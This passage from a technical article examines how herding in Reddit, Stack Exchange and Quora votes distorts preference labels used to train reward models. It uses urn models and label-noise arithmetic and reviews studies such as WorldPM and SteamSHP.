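Alibaba is the clearest case of a large developer using votes. Wang and colleagues report adding WorldPM to the Qwen team's internal training process. They first trained a reward model on Stack Exchange votes, then trained it further on the company's own preference data and used it to train a language model. Anthropic's 2021 work also used votes as a starting point for the reward model. It is unknown how many other companies do this, because most don't publish all their preference data sources.

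Vote-derived datasets remain common in research. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses 18,013 training pairs from SHP's r/explainlikeimfive section and a Stack Exchange dataset in which any two answers with different scores form a pair. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses all of SHP and describes the preferred response as the one Reddit users annotated as more helpful. That description overstates what the voters did, because nobody asked them to compare the two responses.

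Researchers also use votes to test models. The reward-model benchmarks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) include LitBench, whose labels come from upvote counts. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training data from four SHP subreddits and evaluates the results with SteamSHP, a reward model that Stanford trained partly on SHP. If herding in the votes has led SteamSHP to overvalue some trait, a language model that learns the trait from the same votes will score well on this test, while one that avoids it may score worse.

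## How much label error herding can cause

None of the experiments described so far measured how often herding reverses the label on a preference pair. Simple arithmetic can give a rough range, although some inputs have to be invented.

### Two equally good comments

A Pólya urn is a probability model in which early luck reinforces itself. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. At each draw, someone takes a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely at the next draw.

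To apply this to voting, let the balls be points on two equally good comments that both start at 1, as comments on Reddit do. Each new upvote goes to one of the two comments, with a probability equal to its share of the points so far. The first upvote makes the score 2–1 or 1–2. After the second, the possible scores are 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3, and each has a probability of one third:

$$P(3\text{–}1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3} \qquad P(2\text{–}2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

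After 100 upvotes, all 101 possible splits are still equally likely, so 100–0 is as likely as 50–50. One comment ends up with at least twice the other's score in about two thirds of cases, compared with about one in a thousand if the 100 voters had chosen independently.

The comments are equally good, so neither label is wrong, but the dataset records a clear preference between them. Keeping only pairs with a high score ratio, as Stanford suggests, would not remove most of these pairs.

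If one comment gets an extra upvote at the start, so the score is 2–1, the chance that its eventual share of the votes is below x is x². The chance that it finishes ahead is therefore 1 − (½)², or three quarters.

Real readers probably follow the score less closely than this. To weaken the influence, the urn can start with more balls of each colour, which makes each new vote matter less. If there are k balls per comment and one comment gets an extra upvote, the chance that it finishes ahead after many votes is

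$$\frac{1}{2} + \binom{2k}{k}\frac{1}{2^{2k+1}}$$

| Starting balls per comment | Chance that a comment with one extra upvote finishes ahead (50% without it) | Chance of a final ratio of 2 or more without the extra upvote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 35% |
| 10 | 59% | 13% |

The middle row roughly matches the experiment on the news site, where a seeded upvote raised final scores by 25 percent on average. With four balls each, an extra upvote makes the average final split 5 to 4, which is also a 25 percent advantage. The match is loose because comments on the news site did not compete for a fixed number of votes.

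The urn model also leaves out differences in quality, which can help a better answer recover from a bad start. But in Burghardt and colleagues' model, if at least half of people choose the top answer regardless of quality, the better answer isn't guaranteed to end up first, however much better it is.

### When a boost reverses a label

Suppose two answers would have scored 10 and 12 if everyone had voted independently, and a lucky early upvote raises the lower score by 25 percent. It becomes 12.5, and the label flips. If the better answer would have scored 20, the label stays the same. In general, if the better answer would have scored b and the worse one w, the boost reverses the label when

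$$1.25\,w > b, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{b}{w} < 1.25$$

The number of labels that a 25 percent boost in score reverses depends on how many pairs have scores within 25 percent of each other. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) describes the positive scores of comments from six subreddits as following Zipf's law. In its simplest form, this means that the share of comments with a score above s is proportional to 1/s. The ratio between two randomly chosen scores then exceeds r with probability 1/r, so 20 percent of pairs have a ratio below 1.25. If every pair contains one boosted answer, and it is the worse one half the time, the boost reverses 10 percent of the labels.

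This is only an illustration. It ignores that scores are whole numbers and can tie, which matters because slightly more than half of the comments Jaech and colleagues collected had a score of exactly 1.

The boost also varies widely between comments, which the average does not show. Suppose ten comments would each have scored 10 without herding, and herding adds an average of 2.5 points. If each gains 2.5, all ten overtake a rival with 12 points and none overtakes a rival with 20. If one comment gains 25 points and the others gain nothing, the average is the same, but only that comment overtakes either rival. Reddit posts seem closer to the second case, since Glenski and colleagues found that a seeded upvote raised the mean score but not the median. Herding may therefore reverse fewer close pairs than a uniform 25 percent boost would, but more pairs with a wide gap.

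In GuessTheKarma, Reddit's scores disagreed with the majority of players on 32 percent of image pairs. This suggests an approximate upper limit on the share of image labels that herding reverses. The actual share is probably lower, because the 32 percent also includes the effects of ranking, sampling error and differences in taste.

### How many independent votes a score is worth

A large number of votes protects against bad luck only if the voters make different mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two voters, where an error is a departure from what readers would choose on average if each judged alone. Voters who agree because an answer is good do not raise ρ, but voters who follow the same lucky early upvote do. If each vote has variance s², the average of n votes has variance

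$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of m independent votes has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

One hundred votes are worth about 9 independent ones when the correlation between votes (ρ) is 0.1. A thousand votes are worth 9.9, and the limit is 1/ρ, or 10, however many votes are added.

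Suppose 60 of 100 people choose one answer over another. If they chose independently, the lead is two standard errors from a tie, which chance would rarely produce. If their choices carry only as much information as 9 independent ones, the lead is about 0.6 standard errors from a tie, which is weak evidence of which answer people prefer.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but it is close to what the urn implies with four balls per comment, the version that roughly matches the news site. The correlation between any two votes in the urn is 1/(2k + 1), where k is the number of balls per comment. With four balls it is 1/9, so any number of votes carries no more information than nine independent votes. With one ball it is 1/3, and the limit is three votes.

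Researchers have measured correlations like these for panels of language-model judges, because they can check each judge's errors against reference answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes on three datasets, and that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlation was 0.49 on two datasets with labels from people and 0.71 on one with labels from GPT-4, which limits a panel of any size to about 2.0 and 1.4 votes, respectively.

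Forum voters are more varied than language models, which should make their errors less correlated, but they also see one another's votes. Measuring this correlation would require independent judgements of the same answers. The closest available figure comes from Resnick and colleagues, who estimate that a Reddit image's score predicts another person's choice as well as 2.39 independent people would. A correlation of about 0.4 would limit even a large number of votes to roughly that value, though differences in taste between voters and players may explain part of the result.

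### What random errors do to a reward model

Suppose 80 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but 10 percent of the labels flip at random. A then wins the label in 74 percent of comparisons:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). The gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still has the higher reward. More generally, if a share ε of labels flips at random, the observed probability p′ satisfies

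$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips therefore reverse the preference only if more than half of the labels flip, but they do make it harder to detect. At a flip rate of ε, detecting a weak preference as reliably as with unflipped labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at 10 percent and 6 times as many at 30 percent.

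Experiments broadly agree with this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets, none of them made from forum votes. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, their reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as the formula implies, instead of reversing. At the low end of that range, a model that peaked at 70 percent accuracy would fall to about 55 percent, which is only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

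*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The average score was 80 percent with a quarter of the labels randomised and 72 percent with three quarters randomised, though about half of randomised labels should be right by chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels were wrong. The same scaling trend appeared as with clean labels, but with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy.

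Accuracy, however, can understate the damage. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model directly on about 20,000 preference pairs. Flipping 30 percent of the labels at random lowered its accuracy on clean test pairs only from 66.7 to 65.3 percent. But a separate reward model scored its answers higher than those of a model trained on clean labels only 34.5 percent of the time. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, but the size of the gap also affects how the language model changes during training.

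### What errors tied to the text do

Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that repeatedly favour one kind of answer do not. Suppose a forum has careful answers and jokes, and that when people compare one of each independently, they prefer the careful answer 60 percent of the time. Jokes are quick to read, so they collect early upvotes, and herding reverses 30 percent of the labels that should favour the careful answer. It reverses none of those that should favour the joke. The careful answer then wins only 42 percent of the labels:

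$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.42$$

The reward gap changes from 0.41 in favour of careful answers to 0.32 in favour of jokes, although only 18 percent of the labels are wrong. The same number of random errors would have left careful answers preferred in 56 percent of the labels.

In general, if independent readers prefer one kind of answer with probability p, and herding reverses a share f of the labels in its favour, the model learns the opposite preference when

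$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

This threshold is 17 percent for p = 0.6 and 37.5 percent for p = 0.8. Weak preferences are therefore the easiest to reverse.

More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. With 100 such pairs, the 95 percent interval around the observed 42 percent runs from about 32 to 52 percent, so the true preference might still look possible. With 10,000 pairs, the interval runs from 41 to 43 percent. The overall error rate can also look harmless. If only 5 percent of a dataset's pairs compare a joke with a careful answer, the wrong labels make up just 0.9 percent of the dataset, but the model still learns to prefer jokes.

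Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a simulation where each pair has numerical features and the true preference depends on a particular combination of them. With clean labels, the model learned a combination about 9 degrees away from the true one. Across label flip rates from 10 to 40 percent, the angle averaged 22 degrees when flips were random and 34 degrees when they were more common at high values of an irrelevant feature. At a flip rate of 40 percent, the angle for the second kind of error was 58 degrees.

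This extra harm appeared only when the features had a skewed distribution. When the features followed a bell curve, flips tied to an irrelevant feature damaged the direction no more than random flips did. Text features such as length are often skewed, with many short answers and a few very long ones, so the extra harm could occur in forum data.

Herding mostly reverses the labels of pairs that are close in quality, which may limit the damage. Luo and colleagues point out that clear-cut comparisons determine which features a model rewards, while close ones determine how large the reward gaps are. If the errors on close pairs are unrelated to the text, they should mainly distort the size of the gaps.

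Errors on close pairs are also hard to find. Suppose someone knows the true reward gap d between two answers and has to decide from one label whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible chance of a mistake is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

This is 20 percent for a gap of 1.39 and 48 percent, little better than guessing, for a gap of 0.1.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also assumes that the chance of a flipped label depends on the content of the two responses. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several kinds of content-dependent errors in simulated robots that learned from preferences between movements. In some settings, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels performed much worse with these errors than with random ones, and in most settings,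 methods without a filter did better. But for a simulated walking robot, errors tied to the force in its joints were easier to handle than random ones, so content-dependent errors are not always more harmful.

### Which answers attract early votes

The joke example assumes that some kinds of answer get early votes for reasons unrelated to their value. Paul Graham, who created Hacker News, makes a similar argument about links and calls it the Fluff Principle. Readers can upvote an amusing cartoon almost at once, and a rant with a rousing title without reading it, but a new theorem takes work to judge. He argues that the links that are easiest to judge will take over a site that ranks by votes unless the site prevents it. His argument is based on running a site, not on measurement, and answers to a question may differ less than links do in how easy they are to judge.

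Quick answers can do well despite being worse, as *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* found for early comments in mental health forums. ChatGPT-4 rated the quality of 3.16 million Reddit comments on seven criteria, including relevance, empathy and clarity. Comments posted in the first half hour scored lower on all seven than those posted in the next half hour. Across all comments, those ranked higher by votes tended to have higher quality, but the correlation was only 0.08. The ratings may miss what readers valued, such as advice from someone who had been through the same experience.

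The top tenth of comments by rank scored higher on clarity than the next tenth, but lower on empathy and encouragement. The lower scores came from the order of tied comments, so they are not evidence that voters prefer clear wording to kindness. Reddit lists older comments first when votes are tied, and when the researchers shuffled the ties, the top tenth scored higher than the next tenth on all seven criteria. Ties do not produce preference pairs, so this problem does not directly affect vote labels, although a higher position can bring a comment more votes later.

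*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) cites earlier work in which the first answers on Stack Overflow tended to come from expert users with high reputations. An early advantage could therefore favour good answers there but weaker ones in a support forum. In the paper's own analysis of Stack Exchange, an answer's age had little effect on voters.

The evidence on length is also mixed. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) mentions, but does not test, a theory among Reddit users that the voting system favours short comments because several short ones can earn more upvotes than one long one for the same effort. On Stack Exchange, *The Myopia of Crowds* found that longer answers tended to gain votes.

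Voters' agreement with an answer may matter too. Participants in the survey of Reddit users described earlier said they were more likely to upvote views they shared. If early readers share a popular opinion, answers that express it could get more early upvotes than others, but the survey did not cover when people vote.

Jaech and colleagues compared the influence of text with that of timing. They took sets of ten comments posted consecutively in the same discussion and tried to predict which would score highest. Random guesses were right 15 to 19 percent of the time, and predictions from timing and the structure of the discussion were right 22 to 31 percent. Adding information about the text and the author improved the predictions by 2 to 5 percentage points in four subreddits and made them slightly worse in the other two.

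Their classifiers could distinguish comments with positive scores from those with negative scores about 80 percent of the time, but high scores from middling ones only 62 percent of the time. The difference between a very popular comment and an ordinary one may therefore have little to do with the text. In that case, many herding errors at the top of a discussion would be closer to random noise than to a consistent bias. But these were simple classifiers from 2015, and a modern reward model may find patterns in the text that they missed. The classifiers also predicted final scores, so their results do not show which features attracted the first votes.

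The features that voters reward also differ between communities. Jaech and colleagues found that an author's reputation helped predict scores most in r/AskScience, where readers value expertise. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that r/worldnews and r/worldpolitics both favoured objective comments, less negative comments and longer words. Mixing pairs from many subreddits could dilute a bias found in only one of them, but it would not remove a bias that most of them share, such as an advantage for answers that readers can judge at a glance.

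## What reward models trained on votes learn

By early 2023, Stanford had released its Reddit dataset and two reward models, SteamSHP. Both are versions of FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google, trained on the Reddit pairs and on helpfulness labels that Anthropic had collected from people. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred response in 72.8 percent of test pairs, and the smaller, with 780 million, did so in 72.0 percent.

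Both models are small and old by current standards, but later work has returned to questions raised by Stanford's advice to other developers. Stanford reported that a single model's accuracy ranged from 65 to 80 percent across subreddits, and warned that a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one, such as cars after cooking. It also recommended training on pairs with a high score ratio. On r/AskCulinary, a model trained only on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 was more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, even though it had seen less data.

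### Why accuracy on held-out votes cannot reveal herding

These accuracies show how well a model predicts votes on posts it has not seen. But the people who voted on those posts could also see earlier votes. The test labels therefore contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, and a model can improve its test accuracy by learning those errors.

In the earlier forum example, independent readers prefer a careful answer to a joke 60 percent of the time, but herding leaves the careful answer ahead in only 42 percent of the labels. A reward model trained on the votes therefore learns to pick the joke, although it would learn to pick the careful answer if it were trained on independent judgements.

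| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out votes | Accuracy on independent judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on votes, picks the joke | 58% | 40% |
| Trained on independent judgements, picks the careful answer | 42% | 60% |

A developer who tested both models on held-out votes would choose the wrong one.

Random errors in the test labels instead make a model look worse than it is. If 10 percent of labels were flipped at random, SteamSHP's 72.8 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of 78.5 percent. As a measure of how well the model judges answers, the published figure could therefore be too low if the label errors are random, or too high if they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

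Researchers could measure the effect of herding directly by training two otherwise identical reward models on votes for the same answers, one on votes cast with scores visible and the other on votes cast with scores hidden. They could then test both models on new votes of each kind. The difference in accuracy on hidden-score votes would show how much herding in the training data had reduced accuracy. None of the studies described here did this, so the available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from testing vote-trained models on something other than votes.

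### Votes from three forums compared

Wang and colleagues ran several such experiments while developing WorldPM. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit or Quora and measured how often each version picked the better response in five tests. They also tested ArmoRM, an open reward model, for comparison.

The first test uses choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. The second pairs right and wrong answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4 produced most of the labels for RMB, and people checked them. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix several kinds of task, including reasoning, safety and spotting planted mistakes.

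| Test (% correct) | Quora votes | Reddit votes | Stack Exchange votes | Stack Exchange votes, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena choices | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Right answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

The Arena test comes closest to independent judgement, because its users choose without seeing how anyone else chose. The model trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted these choices slightly better than ArmoRM did, while the model trained on Reddit votes was only 5 points better than guessing. Stronger herding and ranking effects on Reddit could produce this gap, since its threads are longer and more of their comments go unseen. But the sites also differ in subject matter and style, and Wang and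 colleagues cite Stack Exchange's stricter quality control.

Training on mathematics votes alone worked about as well as training on votes from all of Stack Exchange, even for predicting choices between general chatbot answers. This seems to conflict with Stanford's warning about unrelated subreddits, but that warning concerns votes in another community, which depend partly on that community's customs. Most of the tests in the table instead reward qualities, such as correctness, that matter on any topic.

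### Which tests improve with more votes

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked each model's loss on twelve tests during training.

Training on more votes clearly helped on adversarial tests, which pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains a planted error or misses the point of the question. At every model size, the loss on these tests followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the training data reduced it by about the same percentage. On six other tests, which had objectively right answers, the largest model improved on all six, the middle one improved a little on two but got worse on some of the harder tests, and the smallest improved on none.

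In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. One chatbot gave a false proof that it must, and the other gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred the false proof. WorldPM gave the counterexample a reward of 0.76 and the false proof −1.84, which implies a 93 percent chance that people prefer the counterexample. A model can evidently learn things from the votes of people who know a subject that one independent judge gets wrong.

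More training data did not improve any of the models on the three subjective tests, which used Arena choices, trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgements. The loss soon levelled off or rose.

A rising loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model picks the preferred answer less often. Suppose it picks correctly 65 percent of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 90 percent. Its average loss is

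$$-0.65 \log 0.9 - 0.35 \log 0.1 \approx 0.87$$

This is worse than the loss of 0.69 it would get by assigning a 50% probability to each option in every pair. A model's loss can therefore rise if it becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more data still did not help when Wang and colleagues rescaled the rewards to fit each test, which corrects for overconfidence.

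They suspect a conflict over style. Some judges prefer long, heavily formatted answers, while WorldPM came to rely less on such features as it trained. To check this, they predicted each judge's choice from a weighted sum of two differences between the responses, one in reward (D) and one in style (Z):

$$R = \alpha D + \beta Z$$

Here Z covers length and the number of lists, headers and bold passages. Controlling for style substantially changed the results for Arena and GPT-4, and the 72-billion-parameter model then generally did better than the 7-billion one. It changed almost nothing for HelpSteer2, so style doesn't explain why more data didn't help there.

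Herding could explain these results. If early votes consistently favour some kinds of answer, training on more votes will teach a model that pattern more precisely without bringing it closer to what people prefer when they judge alone. On questions with right answers, the knowledge in the votes may outweigh this bias. But Stack Exchange voters and HelpSteer2's annotators may instead value different things, and the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

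### Reliance on length

Early in training, WorldPM mostly followed length. It was right in 82 percent of held-out Stack Exchange pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, but in only 57 percent of those in which it was the shorter. To see what this implies, suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of all pairs. The model would then choose the longer answer in about 66 percent:

$$0.6 \times 0.82 + 0.4 \times 0.43 \approx 0.66$$

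It would be exaggerating a real tendency in the votes. With more training, accuracy on the second group rose while accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, so the model depended less on length. Larger models also depended less on length. When Wang and colleagues had WorldPM choose the best of 256 answers to each prompt, its choices became shorter as training went on.

Throughout training, the model's predictions remained more closely tied to answer length than the votes were. More data narrowed this gap, but the votes may favor long answers partly because of a bias, for example if authors with gold badges tend to write longer answers. More pairs from the same site would not remove that bias.

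### Votes as a starting point for other labels

Developers can also train a reward model first on votes and then on other preference labels. Wang and colleagues tested this with three datasets of different sizes. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, adjusted for style, without and with the earlier training on votes.

| Later training data | Arena choices | Mathematics | Spotting flawed answers |
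|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 83.1 → 89.8 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 87.3 → 88.1 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

Training on votes first helped most when there were few other labels, and it helped more with mathematics than with people's choices in the Arena. Results on safety tests were mixed.

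The benefit carried over to language models trained with the reward models. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of which had first learned from votes, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter language model. The language model trained with the reward model that had learned from votes scored 64.5 on the company's coding test, compared with 56.6 for the other, and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 73.5. On open-ended questions, the difference was only about 1 point.

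These results make a good practical case for using votes, but some of the gain may not come from the votes. The comparison models were not further trained on Stack Exchange, so training on millions of technical answers might have helped regardless of which answers scored higher. Training another model on the same answers with shuffled labels would show how much the votes contributed.

### Small and large vote gaps

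Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments deal more directly with noise in the votes. In one, they grouped pairs of answers by the difference between their vote scores and trained a separate model on each group. If an answer with 2 votes is barely more likely to be better than one with 1, models trained on pairs with such small differences should do worse.

The size of the vote gap made little difference on average. Across the five tests used to compare the forums, the model trained on gaps of 1 or 2 votes averaged 70.3 percent, and the one trained on gaps of 11 or more averaged 70.7. But the small-gap model scored 5.3 points lower on RewardBench (79.9 against 85.2) and 4.1 points higher on RM-Bench (75.2 against 71.1).

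This would be surprising if voters were independent, because labels with large vote gaps should then be much more accurate. If 60 percent of readers prefer the better of two answers, a label based on one reader's choice is right 60 percent of the time, and a label based on the majority of 21 readers is right about 83 percent of the time.

Herding may explain this. When two answers have scores of 1 and 0, the one voter probably had no earlier score to follow, so the vote may be an independent judgement. A gap of 11 involves more voters, but many of them saw that one answer was already ahead, so their votes widen the gap without adding much information.

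But reward models tolerate random label errors well, so labels of quite different quality can produce models with similar accuracy. The experiment shows that developers don't need to discard Stack Exchange pairs with close scores, but the labels on those pairs could still be noisier than the others.

This conflicts with Stanford's advice to prefer pairs with a high score ratio, perhaps partly because the two teams measured the gap differently. Scores of 101 and 90 differ by 11 votes but have a ratio of only 1.1, while scores of 2 and 1 differ by one vote and have a ratio of 2. Stanford also combined its ratio preference with a limit of five pairs per post when training its r/AskCulinary model. The limit alone might have improved accuracy by keeping the model from memorising comments that appear in many pairs.

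The choice of test may matter more. Stanford measured accuracy on held-out Reddit votes, and a model may learn what becomes popular on Reddit most easily from comments with a big lead. Learning this improves its predictions of Reddit votes whether or not the popular comments are better. The advantage of large gaps mostly disappeared on WorldPM's tests, which did not use forum votes. Tests like WorldPM's are more relevant for a general assistant.

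### Filtering votes with another reward model

In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues scored both answers in each pair with a 72-billion-parameter reward model from the Qwen team and discarded the pair if the less upvoted answer scored higher. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the remaining pairs.

Filtering raised the average over the five tests from 62.8 to 72.2 percent for Quora, but only from 71.7 to 72.5 percent for Stack Exchange. Using two reward models to filter a larger Stack Exchange sample also raised the average only slightly, from 72.4 to 73.6 percent.

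Quora's votes therefore seem to contain much less usable information than Stack Exchange's before filtering. The small gain for Stack Exchange could mean that its votes rarely conflict with the filter, or that the conflicts are random errors that largely cancel out in a big dataset. A filter also can't remove errors it shares with the votes. If early votes and the existing reward model both favour confident-sounding answers, the mistaken labels stay in the data.

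Wang and colleagues also trained models on the discarded pairs, and these models did far worse than chance. The one trained on the pairs that conflicted most with the filter picked the better response in only 15.8 percent of RewardBench pairs. Reversing its choices would give 84.2 percent accuracy, about as good as a model trained on the pairs the filter kept. They base their argument against filtering on this result.

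The same result would appear if every vote label were random. The filter would keep the labels that happened to match the existing reward model and discard the rest. A new model trained on the kept labels would learn to imitate the existing model, and one trained on the discarded labels would learn the opposite preferences. The experiment shows that filtering copies one model's preferences into another, but it can't show whether the discarded votes reflected voters' preferences, herding or noise.

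### What different communities reward

Stanford's finding that models transfer poorly between subreddits suggests that voters reward different things in different communities. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) examined these differences with a reward model built around 19 attributes of a comment. Nine describe its style, such as politeness, humour and verbosity, and ten describe values, such as tradition or achievement.

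They had a large language model rewrite comments at five levels of each attribute without changing the meaning. Small models learned from these rewrites to identify which of two comments had more of an attribute. The reward model combined the small models' internal representations with the text and weighted each attribute according to the context.

Across 45 subreddits, verbosity had the most weight in r/AskHistorians and the least in r/NoStupidQuestions. Supportiveness had the most weight in r/raisedbynarcissists, a support forum, and sarcasm in r/MaliciousCompliance, where people tell stories about following bad instructions literally. These weights measure how much the model used an attribute, not whether the attribute caused people to vote. The attributes are also only weakly related to votes. The correlation between a comment's length and its score was only 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and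 −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs.

A model trained on votes from all these communities has to average over conflicting customs, some of them useless to an assistant. In r/AskOuija, for example, users spell out answers together, one letter per comment. A small model trained on Reddit votes predicted the preferred comment there 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 53.4 percent for GPT-4o, which had no training on the votes.

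### How much posting time adds

Li and colleagues also compared a model given only the text with one given both the text and timing information. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two comments had the higher vote score.

| Subreddit | Text only | Text and timing |
|---|---|---|
| r/ProgrammerHumor | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| r/NoStupidQuestions | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 76.3% | 79.6% |
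| r/AskHistorians | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| r/confession | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Average of 45 subreddits | 80.9% | 83.7% |
| Average on later data | 56.2% | 68.0% |

Timing raised the average by 2.8 points, and adding all 19 attributes to a model that already had timing raised it by only another 1.2. Timing helps predict votes because it affects how many people see a comment. An assistant's answer has no position in a thread, so this part of the vote score is irrelevant to training an assistant.

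The bottom row is more worrying. The models learned from comments posted in 2022. On comments from January 2023, the text-only model was just 6 points better than guessing, and timing added another 12. A community's tastes are unlikely to change that much in a month, so the text-only model may have learned which topics and running jokes were popular in 2022 more than what makes a comment good.

Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. Some of the later comments may still have been gathering votes when the Reddit data was collected in January 2023, which would make posting time matter more than it does for final scores. Repeating the test with votes from a later date would show how much of the drop remains.

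### Popular stories and jokes

Spangher and colleagues tried to remove cues such as posting time from their vote data and measure what was still predictable. For stories, they used 96,080 replies to r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for fiction written from prompts, and counted a story as popular if it scored at least 10. For jokes, they took 383,786 posts from r/Jokes and compared the top-scoring and bottom-scoring quarters of jokes with similar length, format and topic.

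They balanced the lengths of popular and unpopular stories, because popular ones had been 1.3 times as long. They also kept all stories written for the same prompt in either the training or the test data, so that a model couldn't do well by remembering which prompts had been popular. Reposts cause a similar problem with jokes, so the researchers merged near-duplicates. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a joke-writing competition, treats Reddit votes as noisy labels because they can reflect visibility and timing as well as humour.

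Sometimes a post's own text reveals its popularity. People whose jokes do well add notes such as "thanks for the gold", and a reward model could learn to give high scores to posts with such notes. Spangher and colleagues deleted these notes from the jokes. Some imbalance remained in the stories, with edit notes in 1,439 popular stories and 866 unpopular ones.

To find less obvious cues, they ran three kinds of test on each feature that helped predict votes:

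- They scrambled the words of each text. A feature that still predicts votes afterwards probably reflects vocabulary or formatting, since scrambling destroys the plot of a story or the timing of a joke.
- They compared texts that share a known outside influence, such as the period in which they appeared. A feature that no longer predicts votes within such a group was probably standing in for that influence.
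- They asked a language model whether the feature concerns the quality of the work or the circumstances in which it was posted and collected.

They then removed the features that failed, or adjusted the predictions for them. To check the tests, they added a meaningless footnote mark to 55 percent of popular jokes and 15 percent of unpopular ones, and the tests detected it. They also resampled the jokes so that the posting period strongly predicted popularity, and the tests detected that too. Even before the resampling, the posting period alone ranked a random popular joke above a random unpopular one about 59 percent of the time.

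The model trained on story texts ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 79 percent of the time. Adjusting for the suspect features lowered this to about 74 percent, and the researchers estimate that adjusting for every such feature would lower it to 73, so most of the model's advantage over guessing remains. For jokes, the model reached about 75 percent, and criteria a person could write down accounted for roughly 85 percent of its advantage over guessing.

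Spangher and colleagues also used the models to rank 7,236 stories written by language models. The model trained on the texts ranked stories higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice, while the one based on written criteria ranked them higher for rising tension, dialogue and a satisfying payoff. This suggests that a reward model can learn from votes about qualities of writing that written criteria leave out.

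This kind of screening can miss herding. The tests are meant to detect features that reflect a post's circumstances, but herding can amplify a feature of the work itself. Shareability, for example, was one of the strongest written criteria for jokes, and the researchers count it as a legitimate part of what the community values. A shareable joke may be funnier, or it may be quicker to enjoy and so collect the early votes that later readers follow. Without the vote history, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

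Researchers already use vote predictions to measure quality. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to predict which of two stories would get more upvotes on Reddit, then uses it as a judge of whether changes to another model have made that model more creative. The paper presents each pair to the judge in both orders, in case the judge favours the first story. This corrects for position bias in the judge, but not for position bias or herding in the Reddit votes used to train it.

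## Methods for correcting votes for social influence

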